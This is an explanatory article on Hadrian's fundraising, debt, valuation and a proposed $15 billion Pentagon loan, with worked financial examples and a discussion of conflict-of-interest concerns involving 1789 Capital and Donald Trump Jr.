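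Bloomberg reported on June 23 that Hadrian was discussing a round of up to $1 billion at a valuation of about $7.5 billion. A spokesperson called the information "inaccurate", according to PYMNTS's *AI Factory Startup Hadrian Denies Reported $1 Billion Funding Round* (2026). Six weeks later Hadrian announced a larger round at a higher valuation. If Bloomberg's $7.5 billion included the $1 billion, both rounds valued the company at $6.5 billion before the new investment, so Hadrian may have sold more shares at the price already under discussion.

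### Why Hadrian borrows to buy machines

Venture investors expect to lose money on many companies, so they look for very high returns from the rest. A machine tool earns a steadier, smaller return. Power told Rudansky and colleagues in 2024 that Hadrian would need billions of dollars of equipment, and that the returns on equipment alone "don't work for venture returns". He expected half of the value Hadrian created over the next ten years to come from financial engineering.

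Suppose that a $2 million machining cell earns $450,000 a year for seven years and is then worthless. Hadrian could pay for it entirely with shareholders' money, or borrow $1.6 million at 8% interest and repay the loan over the same seven years. (The earnings and loan terms are invented.)

| | No loan | $1.6 million loan |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders' money | $2,000,000 | $400,000 |
| Yearly earnings | $450,000 | $450,000 |
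| Yearly loan payment | $0 | $307,000 |
| Left over each year | $450,000 | $143,000 |
| Yearly return on shareholders' money | 13% | 30% |
| Left over each year if earnings halve | $225,000 | –$82,000 |

By borrowing, the shareholders more than double their return without giving up any of the company. They also have $1.6 million left to spend on things banks are reluctant to finance, such as software engineers. Banks are more willing to finance a machining cell because they can sell it if the borrower stops paying, which they can't do with two years of an engineer's work.

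As the last row shows, a cell bought with shareholders' money still brings in cash when it loses half its work, but a company that borrowed to buy the cell has to find another $82,000 a year to pay the bank. If the cell stands idle, the company still owes the full $307,000.

The $150 million loan was to help pay for the $200 million Mesa factory. Its terms are not public, but at 8% over seven years, the payments would be $28.8 million a year, nearly as much as the $30 million in revenue that Hadrian expected for 2024. The plant would need a lot of new work to cover payments of that size.

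If a borrower misses payments, lenders can usually seize and sell the collateral. They could probably find a buyer for a standard German milling machine, but custom robots and fixtures would sell for much less. They couldn't resell the 18-inch concrete foundations under Hadrian's machines, which TBPN Digest's *Hadrian raises $260M led by Founders Fund and Lux Capital* (2025) describes. Lenders are also repaid before shareholders if the company fails, so if a plant sat idle, shareholders could lose everything while the bank recovered most of its money.

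Long contracts reduce this danger. In a July 2025 interview with Sourcery, Power discussed financing factories the way solar farms and data centers are financed. A solar farm developer often signs a long-term contract to sell the electricity, then borrows against that income. Hadrian could do the same with a customer that commits to a factory for a decade. Power described such a commitment to TBPN Digest as the far end of Hadrian's factories-as-a-service offer. Hadrian could not borrow much against a small order for parts. In October 2024 it hired a chief financial officer, West Owens, a former vice president of finance at the solar company SolarCity.

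### The $360 million credit line

A revolving credit facility lets a company borrow up to a limit, repay some of the money and borrow it again. The company pays interest on what it has borrowed and usually a small fee on the rest. Hadrian's limit is $360 million, and it has not said how much it has used. If it borrowed $100 million at 7%, it would pay $7 million a year in interest and could still borrow another $260 million.

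Hadrian also has not published the interest rate. For comparison, the data center company Core Scientific arranged a $100 million revolving facility in the same month at 1.75 percentage points above a benchmark rate, according to Cooley's *Core Scientific Secures $600 Million Senior Secured Credit Facilities* (2026). Hadrian may have to pay more because, unlike Core Scientific, it is not a listed company with public accounts.

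Hadrian (2026) says the money is for manufacturing infrastructure, machinery and related hardware across its factories. The limit equals the reported cost of the Cherokee production facility, but Hadrian has not linked the two.

A revolving facility used to buy machinery may expire before the machinery has paid for itself. Banks often provide these facilities for three to five years, while a machining cell might take seven to recover its cost. Hadrian may therefore have to renew or replace the loan before then, and if a plant is idle at the time, banks could demand a higher rate or refuse to lend. Banks can also usually stop further borrowing if the company breaks the loan's conditions.

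Power said the financing facility showed "institutional confidence" in Hadrian's strategy. Eight financial firms arranged it, which suggests that banks were comfortable with the risk, but two of the firms already had ties to Hadrian. J.P. Morgan's parent had just anchored the share sale. Morgan Stanley had arranged the 2025 loan, and its wealth management arm took part in the August round.

### What the August money is for

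Hadrian plans to spend the $1.37 billion on new factories, research and development, and new kinds of production, according to GovCon Wire's *Hadrian Secures $1.4B in Series D Funding Round*. It will also hire technicians and engineers and expand a program that gives factory workers shares. TechFinitive reports that Hadrian plans new production lines for munitions and autonomous systems within a year. According to Axios, the company also plans a new Los Angeles headquarters and a research center in San Francisco, and Power wants teams in Australia, Asia and Europe by December to make parts for NATO.

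The Next Web, by contrast, reports that the money from shares will pay for people and expansion, while a separate line of credit will pay for the factories. That fits Power's stated preference, but a strict division is unlikely because Hadrian's agreement with the Navy alone involves more than $1.5 billion of private capital, over four times the size of the credit line. Unless Hadrian borrows much more or other companies pay a large share, some of the August money will have to go into factories.

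Hadrian plans to add 1,300 workers within a year. If each costs $150,000 a year (an invented average), together they would cost $195 million a year, which the $1.37 billion could cover for about seven years.

The value of technicians' shares depends on details that Hadrian has not published. Venture investors usually buy preferred shares, which let them take their money back before ordinary shareholders get anything. Suppose Hadrian's August investors have that right and another company buys Hadrian for $3 billion. The investors' 17.4% stake would be worth $522 million, so they would take back their $1.37 billion instead. Everyone else would share the remaining $1.63 billion, and some earlier investors might also be paid before the technicians.

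### What would justify $7.87 billion

The latest dollar figure for Hadrian's revenue is its $30 million forecast for 2024, which was two years old when the August round closed. Power later told Breaking Defense that the company had met its projections but would not give the number. The August valuation is 262 times the 2024 forecast. Public companies in related businesses were worth far less per dollar of revenue in October 2025, according to Rudansky and colleagues.

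| Company | Market value | Yearly revenue | Value ÷ revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransDigm | $74.5 billion | $8.6 billion | 8.7 |
| HEICO | $37.3 billion | $4.3 billion | 8.7 |
| AMETEK | $43.5 billion | $7.0 billion | 6.2 |
| Teledyne | $25.2 billion | $5.9 billion | 4.3 |
| Xometry | $2.4 billion | $604 million | 4.0 |
| Proto Labs | $1.3 billion | $509 million | 2.6 |

At TransDigm's ratio of value to revenue, Hadrian would need about $900 million in yearly revenue, 30 times the 2024 forecast, to be worth $7.87 billion. At Proto Labs' ratio, it would need $3 billion. Hadrian's current revenue is probably well above $30 million, so its ratio of 262 exaggerates the gap. But even if revenue had grown another tenfold, to $300 million, Hadrian would be valued at 26 times revenue, three times TransDigm's ratio.

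Kaman, an aerospace manufacturer with $775 million in revenue in 2023, may be a closer match for Hadrian than TransDigm and HEICO, which have unusually high profit margins. The investment firm Arcline bought Kaman in 2024 for $1.8 billion, or 2.3 times revenue. In August, investors valued Hadrian at more than four times that price, though its known revenue was much lower than Kaman's.

Investors are paying for growth. If Hadrian's revenue tripled every year from the $30 million forecast for 2024, it would reach $810 million in 2027. The company also had more to show in August than in January, because it had opened the Mesa and Cherokee factories and signed contracts with the Army and the Navy. These include $900 million, 30 times the 2024 revenue forecast, that the Navy will pay if the submarine work succeeds. Cherokee had not yet delivered any parts in August.

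Power has said that a company like Hadrian either becomes as big as Tesla or the chipmaker TSMC, or dies trying. If he is right, the price can make sense even if Hadrian is unlikely to succeed. A one-in-nine chance of matching TransDigm's $74.5 billion would be worth about $8.3 billion, ignoring the years of waiting and any new shares Hadrian sells in the meantime. The same odds would be terrible for a bank, which can never earn more than its interest. Hadrian's lenders must therefore be relying on the equipment, the contracts or the cash from the share sale for repayment.

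Power plans to list Hadrian on the stock market in 2029 at the earliest. For the August investors to earn 25% a year until then, the company would have to be worth $15.4 billion. At TransDigm's ratio of value to revenue, that would take nearly $1.8 billion in yearly revenue, and more if Hadrian sells new shares before then.

Sceptics think Hadrian's valuation partly reflects enthusiasm for the whole sector. *Hadrian $7.5bn valuation* (Dina, 2026) says that valuations rise this fast only "when a whole theme is running hot". The Next Web reported that private investors put about $35 billion into defense technology startups in the first half of 2026, a record for a six-month period. It warned that such surges often lead to a correction.

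The list of backers is less reassuring than it looks, because at least one had a strategic reason to invest. JPMorganChase invested through its Security and Resiliency Initiative, a $1.5 trillion program for financing industries such as defense, according to Washington Technology's *Hadrian fetches $1.37B to add more automation-intensive factories*. Evertiq's *Hadrian raises $1.4 billion to build automated factories in US* (2026) also lists "major participation" by 1789 Capital, where Donald Trump Jr. is a partner. Other backers include Baillie Gifford and T. Rowe Price, which manage money for ordinary savers as well as wealthy clients and presumably saw accounts that Hadrian has not published.

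## The proposed Pentagon loan and a dozen more factories

The Pentagon is considering lending Hadrian $15 billion, about 11 times what the company raised in its August share sale. Faturechi and Davis reported the talks on November 24, 2026, for the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica, citing interviews and records. The loan would come from the Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital (OSC), which finances companies it considers important to national security.

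Hadrian would use the loan to build a dozen automated factories with other defense companies and possibly commercial companies. The factories would make munitions, drones and other equipment. *As Audits and Investigations Loom, the Pentagon Negotiates a $15B Loan* (Dewey, 2026) also lists submarine components. The wars in Ukraine and Iran have left the US military very short of some munitions, but it is unclear whether the factories would make those.

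According to the Pentagon documents that Faturechi and Davis describe, staff had several concerns about Hadrian, including whether it could expand and hire fast enough. That concern has some basis, since Hadrian did not start hiring at its Alabama plant until six months after the ribbon-cutting.

### What the Pentagon and Hadrian dispute

A Pentagon spokesperson said the talks were at an early stage and denied that the deal was for $15 billion, according to *Pentagon Plots Jaw-Dropping Deal for Don Jr.-Backed Firm* (Kimmins, 2026). The spokesperson also said the amount under discussion was not extraordinary, because the department had agreed to other multibillion-dollar deals that it had not yet announced. The spokesperson's reported reply gave no other figure, so the true amount could be slightly or much smaller.

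Hadrian did not respond to ProPublica, according to Raw Story's *Alarm bells as Don Jr.-linked startup could ink massive $15 billion Pentagon* (2026). The company later said that the report mischaracterized the talks and that the proposed loan involved a consortium of manufacturers, according to Faisal's *Pentagon Weighs Historic $15 Billion Loan to AI Defense Startup Hadrian* (2026). The Intellectualist, a newsletter, gives a similar account of the reply in *Trump Jr.-Linked Startup Could Get $15 Billion Loan Backed by U.S. Taxpayers* (2026). Both accounts are secondhand, but they fit the Pentagon documents, which already mention partner companies.

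The most important question is who would owe the money. If Hadrian borrowed the full amount and a partner dropped out, Hadrian would still have to repay the loan for that partner's factory. If each partner instead borrowed for its own factory, Hadrian might owe very little and earn fees for building and running the plants. Neither Hadrian nor the Pentagon appears to have named the partners or explained how they would share the debt.

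The Pentagon had not announced an approval by November 27, and no decision seems to have become public since.

### How the Office of Strategic Capital lends

The OSC began under the Biden administration. Congress authorized it to make direct loans, guarantee loans and give companies technical assistance. With a guarantee, a bank provides the money and the government covers some or all of the loss if the borrower fails to repay.

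Under federal budget rules, an agency making a loan needs an appropriation only for what it expects the loan to cost the government, mainly through defaults and below-market interest rates. The Treasury provides the rest. If the OSC expected to lose 10% of a $15 billion loan, it would need $1.5 billion from its budget, but if it expected to lose 2%, it would need $300 million. The loss is hard to estimate for a young company with no public accounts, and an optimistic estimate makes a large loan much easier to approve.

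The Trump administration increased the office's lending authority from about $1 billion to $200 billion, according to ProPublica, whose reporters interviewed more than a dozen people who had worked at or dealt with the office. A $15 billion loan would use 7.5% of that authority.

The office also chooses borrowers differently now. Under Biden, companies applied through an open process that the people involved admitted was slow. The venture fund Mare Liberum went through about ten months of vetting for a loan of up to $150 million, according to Fortune (2026). The office had selected 23 of more than 386 applicants to that program. A former OSC official told ProPublica that the Trump administration prefers to seek out the companies it wants. However, a White House official said that Hadrian approached the Pentagon, according to Raw Story.

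The OSC's director would have to approve the loan, according to the investment website HedgeCo.Net's *Pentagon Weighs Loan of Up to $15 Billion to Hadrian Automation* (2026). The office often starts with a conditional commitment, an agreement to lend once the borrower has met stated conditions. As an invented example, it might require Hadrian to raise $3 billion privately, sign customers for the first four factories and pledge the machines as collateral. If Hadrian raised only $1 billion, the OSC could refuse to pay out anything. The talks have not yet produced a conditional commitment, so Hadrian cannot yet count on the money.

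### The rule against purely military borrowers

Congress also restricted what the OSC can finance. Dewey describes a ban on loans to companies whose products have only military applications, while Raw Story describes a ban on financing projects with only military uses.

The difference could decide whether Hadrian qualifies. It passes easily as a company because it has made parts for commercial rockets and satellites. But a factory that makes only missile parts would fail a test applied to each project. According to Raw Story, one Pentagon document says the new factories could shift to commercial work. That statement may be an attempt to satisfy the rule.

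Almost any machine shop could make that argument, since a mill that cuts missile fins can also cut pump housings. If the possibility of commercial work is enough, the rule excludes very little. A stricter lender could ask for commercial orders before releasing the money, or at least a plan that includes the cost of new fixtures and the time customers would need to approve the parts. Bringing in commercial partners from the start would be the most convincing way to comply.

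### How the loan compares with others

Dewey gives the size of several deals the OSC has made under the second Trump administration. The ReElement figure comes from Bloomberg's *Pentagon Lends $700 Million to Vulcan, ReElement for Magnets* (2025).

| Borrower | Business | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| ReElement Technologies | Materials for rare-earth magnets | $80 million |
| MP Materials | Rare earths | $150 million |
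| Neros | Drones | $450 million |
| Phoenix Tailings | Rare earths | $500 million |
| Vulcan Elements | Rare-earth magnets | $620 million |
| Performance Drone Works | Drones | $820 million |
| Wolfspeed | Semiconductors | $1.5 billion |
| Hadrian (under discussion) | Automated factories | $15 billion |

The first seven deals in the table add up to $4.1 billion, so a $15 billion loan would be more than three and a half times their total. The table leaves out deals that the Pentagon says it has not announced, and those deals may make Hadrian's loan look less unusual.

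The office's largest deals have grown quickly. In a letter to the White House published by Senator Warren's office, Democratic lawmakers called Vulcan's $620 million loan the largest the OSC had ever made. The office's commitment to Wolfspeed is about two and a half times that.

Wolfspeed had decades of experience and roughly $750 million in yearly revenue, so its commitment was worth about two years of sales. Hadrian's $15 billion would be 500 times the $30 million in revenue it expected for 2024, or 50 times its revenue if that has since grown tenfold. Despite its experience, Wolfspeed went through bankruptcy in 2025.

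Vulcan is more like Hadrian because it was also a young company planning to expand rapidly. Its estimated value before the loan was about $200 million, according to IBTimes UK, so the government committed roughly three times that amount. Hadrian's loan would be 1.9 times its August valuation. The proposal is less extreme by that measure than a deal the OSC has already made, but the government would have 24 times as much money at risk.

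Other parts of the government have made commitments of this size. In June 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) issued a $17.5 billion conditional loan commitment for equipment for ten nuclear reactors. The commitment covers five projects sponsored by utilities and energy companies, an average of $3.5 billion each. Utilities usually have millions of customers who pay monthly bills, which makes repayment much easier to predict.

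### What each factory would cost

Fifteen billion dollars divided among twelve factories is $1.25 billion each. Mesa cost $200 million, so each new factory would get more than six times as much. The Navy's program in Alabama is a closer match, with $2.4 billion for three plants, or $800 million each.

At Mesa's cost of about $700 per square foot, $1.25 billion would pay for a plant of 1.8 million square feet. Twelve such plants would cover more than 21 million square feet, compared with the 2.85 million Hadrian has now. The company may instead be planning smaller factories with more expensive contents. Munitions plants that handle explosives need blast walls and safe distances between buildings, and an assembly line for complete drones needs a stock of motors, batteries and electronics. The loan might also cover wages and materials until customers start paying.

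Hiring would be at least as hard as finding the money. If each factory needed 900 people, the number Hadrian hopes to employ at Cherokee by the end of 2029, all twelve would need 10,800. The company had about 700 employees in August. Partners could supply some workers, and Hadrian's 30-day training would help with technicians, but each plant would also need experienced programmers, welders, maintenance staff and managers.

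Construction could also take years. Hadrian opened two large plants in the first three months of 2026. If it opened two every year, the dozen would take six years to open. Reaching full production would take longer, and Cherokee's schedule allows up to two years for that after opening.

### What Hadrian would have to earn

The interest rate and repayment period are not public. Suppose the OSC lends the full $15 billion at 5%, and Hadrian repays it in 20 equal yearly payments. Each payment is:

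$15 billion × 0.05 ÷ (1 − 1.05⁻²⁰) = $1.2 billion

Over 20 years Hadrian would pay about $24 billion, including $9 billion in interest. Each factory would have to contribute $100 million a year.

Most of Hadrian's revenue would go to wages, materials and other running costs, leaving only the remainder for the lender. The table shows how much revenue Hadrian would need to pay the lender if different shares were left over. The highest share, 46%, matches the best margin before interest, tax and depreciation among the aerospace suppliers mentioned earlier.

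| Share of revenue left for loan payments | Yearly revenue needed | Per factory |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $12 billion | $1 billion |
| 20% | $6 billion | $500 million |
| 30% | $4 billion | $330 million |
| 46% | $2.6 billion | $220 million |

About 20% seems reasonable for a well-run parts maker, and would require $6 billion in revenue a year. That is about 13% of what all American machine shops take in, according to the Mewayz figures, and 200 times Hadrian's forecast for 2024. Even in the most favorable row, Hadrian would need almost 90 times that forecast.

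If the factories made complete drones and munitions, Hadrian could more easily reach $6 billion in yearly revenue, because finished products sell for much more than their machined parts. But it would have to buy motors, explosives and electronics, so a smaller share of the revenue would be left to repay the loan. If 10% were left, Hadrian would need $12 billion a year, more than the average of $8.4 billion a year that the Army can spend at most under its new contract for PAC-3 MSE interceptors.

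A lender would also want some margin for error. If the OSC required Hadrian to have $1.50 available for every dollar it owed, the company would need $1.8 billion a year after running costs, or $9 billion in revenue if it kept 20% after those costs. If partners in the consortium were responsible for two-thirds of the debt, Hadrian's payments would fall to $400 million a year and the revenue it needed to $2 billion, before adding the margin for error.

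The first payment could also fall due before most of the factories had made anything. A lender can solve this by letting interest build up. Mare Liberum's loan, for example, accrues interest that the fund doesn't pay for ten years. If Hadrian paid nothing for three years, its debt would grow to $17.4 billion, and it would then owe 20 payments of about $1.4 billion each.

The machines may also wear out before Hadrian has paid for them. With no delay in payments, it would still owe $11.3 billion after seven years, the working life assumed earlier for an automated cell. Buildings, power connections and foundations last much longer, and a shop can rebuild a good milling machine, but Hadrian would still need to save for replacements while repaying the original loan. A shorter loan for the machines and a longer one for the buildings would better match how long each lasts.

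### When the lender is also the customer

Former Defense Department officials told Faturechi and Davis that the deal could conflict with long-standing guidance on protecting taxpayers' money. The government would lend Hadrian money to expand, then presumably award it contracts, and Hadrian could repay the loan with income from those contracts. Full repayment would therefore not prove that the factories were worth building, because the Pentagon might have paid too much for their products.

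Suppose the Pentagon needs a batch of missile parts, and a competitor offers them for $100 million while Hadrian asks $110 million. If the parts are equally good, the competitor should normally win. But if losing the order made Hadrian even one percentage point more likely to default on $15 billion, the government's expected loss could rise by as much as $150 million, so paying Hadrian's higher price would look cheaper. Other companies might stop bidding if they expected to lose.

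The Pentagon could limit the damage by keeping the officials who award contracts separate from those who manage the loan. It could also publish Hadrian's prices and let an outside body compare them with competitors' prices. These measures would work better for a $150 million loan than for one so large that everyone in the department would know about it.

Commercial customers would help more. If a third of the factories' revenue came from energy companies or commercial satellite makers, repayment of the loan would depend less on the Pentagon's own purchases, and the Pentagon could compare its prices with market prices. This is probably the best reason for Congress's rule against purely military borrowers.

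### 1789 Capital and Donald Trump Jr.

The president's eldest son, Donald Trump Jr., is a partner at 1789 Capital, a Florida venture capital firm that invested in Hadrian in 2025 and again in August 2026. He joined the firm in November 2024, shortly after his father won the election. The firm says it has a minority stake in Hadrian but has not disclosed the size.

The loan could make that stake much more valuable. After the government announced its support for Vulcan, which 1789 had also backed, Vulcan's estimated value rose about tenfold, to nearly $2 billion. If 1789 owned 5% of Hadrian (a made-up figure), its stake would have been worth $394 million at the August valuation and would gain the same amount if the company's value doubled. Trump Jr.'s share of any gain is unknown.

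The firm, Trump Jr. and the Pentagon all deny any improper influence. 1789 says it stays out of government contracts sought by the companies it invests in. Alan Garten, Trump Jr.'s lawyer, said his client played no part in Hadrian being considered for any contract and is not involved in its operations. The Pentagon said investors and political connections "play absolutely no role" in its funding decisions.

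The suspicion comes partly from the Pentagon's conditional loan to Vulcan. 1789 took part in a $65 million funding round that Vulcan announced in August 2025. An official involved in the deal told ProPublica that OSC staff learned in September or October that the White House wanted the office to fund the company. The Pentagon announced the loan on November 21, a very short time compared with Mare Liberum's ten months. 1789 said it had no role in the loan and did not know about it before it was public, according to a ProPublica article reposted by Representative Jason Crow's office.

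Hadrian's case is different if the White House official is right that the company made the first approach. No public evidence shows that Trump Jr. or 1789 asked anyone to consider the loan. Raw Story also reports that Hadrian's chief executive gave nearly half a million dollars to Republican groups in July 2026. Such donations are legal and common among defense contractor executives, but giving that much a few months before such a large request attracts attention.

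Representative Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, has been investigating 1789 since August. On November 23 he asked Hadrian and three other companies for two years of communications with the firm, according to the Associated Press's *House Democrat expands investigation into Donald Trump Jr.'s investment firm* (Swenson, 2026). He wants to know whether Trump Jr. used inside information to bring about or anticipate government decisions that benefited the companies.

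Raskin notes that Hadrian won its first federal contracts, worth nearly $1 billion, in March 2026, after 1789 had invested. That order is weak evidence by itself that 1789 influenced the awards, because venture firms look for companies that are about to win large contracts and so will often invest first anyway. The Army also gave a similar $80 million contract to Siemens's American government business, which got it without money from 1789. A better test would be whether companies backed by 1789 win contracts more often, or on better terms, than similar companies it hasn't backed.

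Some of the criticism is also imprecise. House Judiciary Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Raskin Demands Records From Four Companies* (2026) says the administration "spent $1 billion in taxpayer funds", apparently meaning Hadrian's contracts. But the Navy pays its $900 million only as the Alabama plant demonstrates results, so much of that money may still be unspent.

1789's lawyer, Bill Burck, called Raskin's claims "personal attacks untethered to actual evidence". Trump Jr. has said he understands why people worry about corruption but that they are wrong, and that he has been investing for decades.

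As a member of the minority, Raskin can only request information. He is due to become the committee's chairman in January, when Democrats take control of Congress, and chairmen can usually issue subpoenas. Hadrian may still find it difficult to answer, because on November 20 President Trump ordered federal contractors to consult the administration about inquiries from Congress and to withhold communications that the White House considers privileged. Raskin calls the order "blatantly unlawful".

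The Pentagon's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, announced a separate audit the same day, four days before ProPublica's report. The audit will examine whether the department followed the law when it made awards, with particular attention to its controls against improper influence and leaks of nonpublic information. The auditors plan to choose a sample that includes contracts, loans and equity investments, giving priority to the largest awards.

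The notice, as Dewey quotes it, does not mention Hadrian. The auditors could include the company's Navy agreement because of its size, but a loan still under negotiation may not count as an award. A clean audit of earlier deals would therefore be reassuring about the Pentagon's procedures, but it would not settle whether this loan was a good idea, since a loan can be free of corruption and still be too large. A loan can also be good for the country even though a well-connected investor profits from it.

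### The case for lending

Factories need a lot of money for a long time, and venture capital is an expensive way to provide it. If Hadrian raised $15 billion by selling new shares at its August valuation, the new investors would own 66% of the company. Private lenders would charge more than the government and probably want their money back sooner. At 8% over seven years, the yearly payment would be $2.9 billion instead of $1.2 billion. If Hadrian had 20% of its revenue left over for loan payments, it would need $14.4 billion in revenue instead of $6 billion.

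Cheap loans could also pay for machines that the military needs in wartime but that would sit idle in peacetime and lose private investors money. It makes sense for the government to bear some of the cost, which is much lower with a loan than with a grant if the borrower repays. If the first factories succeed, they might also convince banks to finance later ones without government help, which is one of the OSC's aims.

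There is also a reasonable argument for giving much of the work to one operator, because identical factories can share programs, staff and fixes, while a dozen separate companies would each have to solve the same problems. If Hadrian's methods work as well as it says, dividing the money equally among weaker companies would produce fewer parts.

### The case against lending so much to one company

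Hadrian has not yet shown that it can copy one factory. It may well succeed, but the Pentagon would learn a lot by waiting for results from Mesa and Cherokee before paying for twelve more.

Concentration also makes a very large loss more likely. Suppose any borrower has a 20% chance of failing and repaying nothing. The government expects to lose $3 billion whether it lends $15 billion to one company or $1.25 billion to each of twelve. But lending to one company carries a 20% chance of losing everything, while lending to twelve that succeed or fail independently carries only about a 0.4% chance of losing more than half the money. The real difference would be smaller, because a drop in weapons orders would hurt all twelve companies and lenders usually recover something. However, twelve plants that run on Opus would also share its faults, and a serious software error or cyberattack could stop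 them all at once.

The Pentagon could also find it very hard to refuse a company that owed it $15 billion. If Hadrian needed another $2 billion to finish the last few factories, officials might approve the money mainly to avoid admitting a loss. Cheap loans to Hadrian would disadvantage its competitors, including the small shops whose disappearance is one of the reasons for building new capacity. A former official familiar with the OSC told ProPublica that some senior leaders seemed to want to use the office for deals beyond its mandate, and that a loan this large could damage the office's credibility with the new Congress.

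The Navy's Alabama agreement was more cautious because private money went in first and public money came after results. If Hadrian alone borrowed $15 billion from the government, the loan would be more than seven times the total the company has raised.

The OSC could apply the Navy's approach by lending in stages. It might lend $2.5 billion for two factories and release the rest once their parts passed inspection and customers had ordered enough to cover the loan payments. If the plants failed, the government would lose at most a sixth of the $15 billion. But on Cherokee's schedule, lending in stages would delay the start of the other ten factories by about two years, which could matter a great deal if the military needs the munitions sooner.
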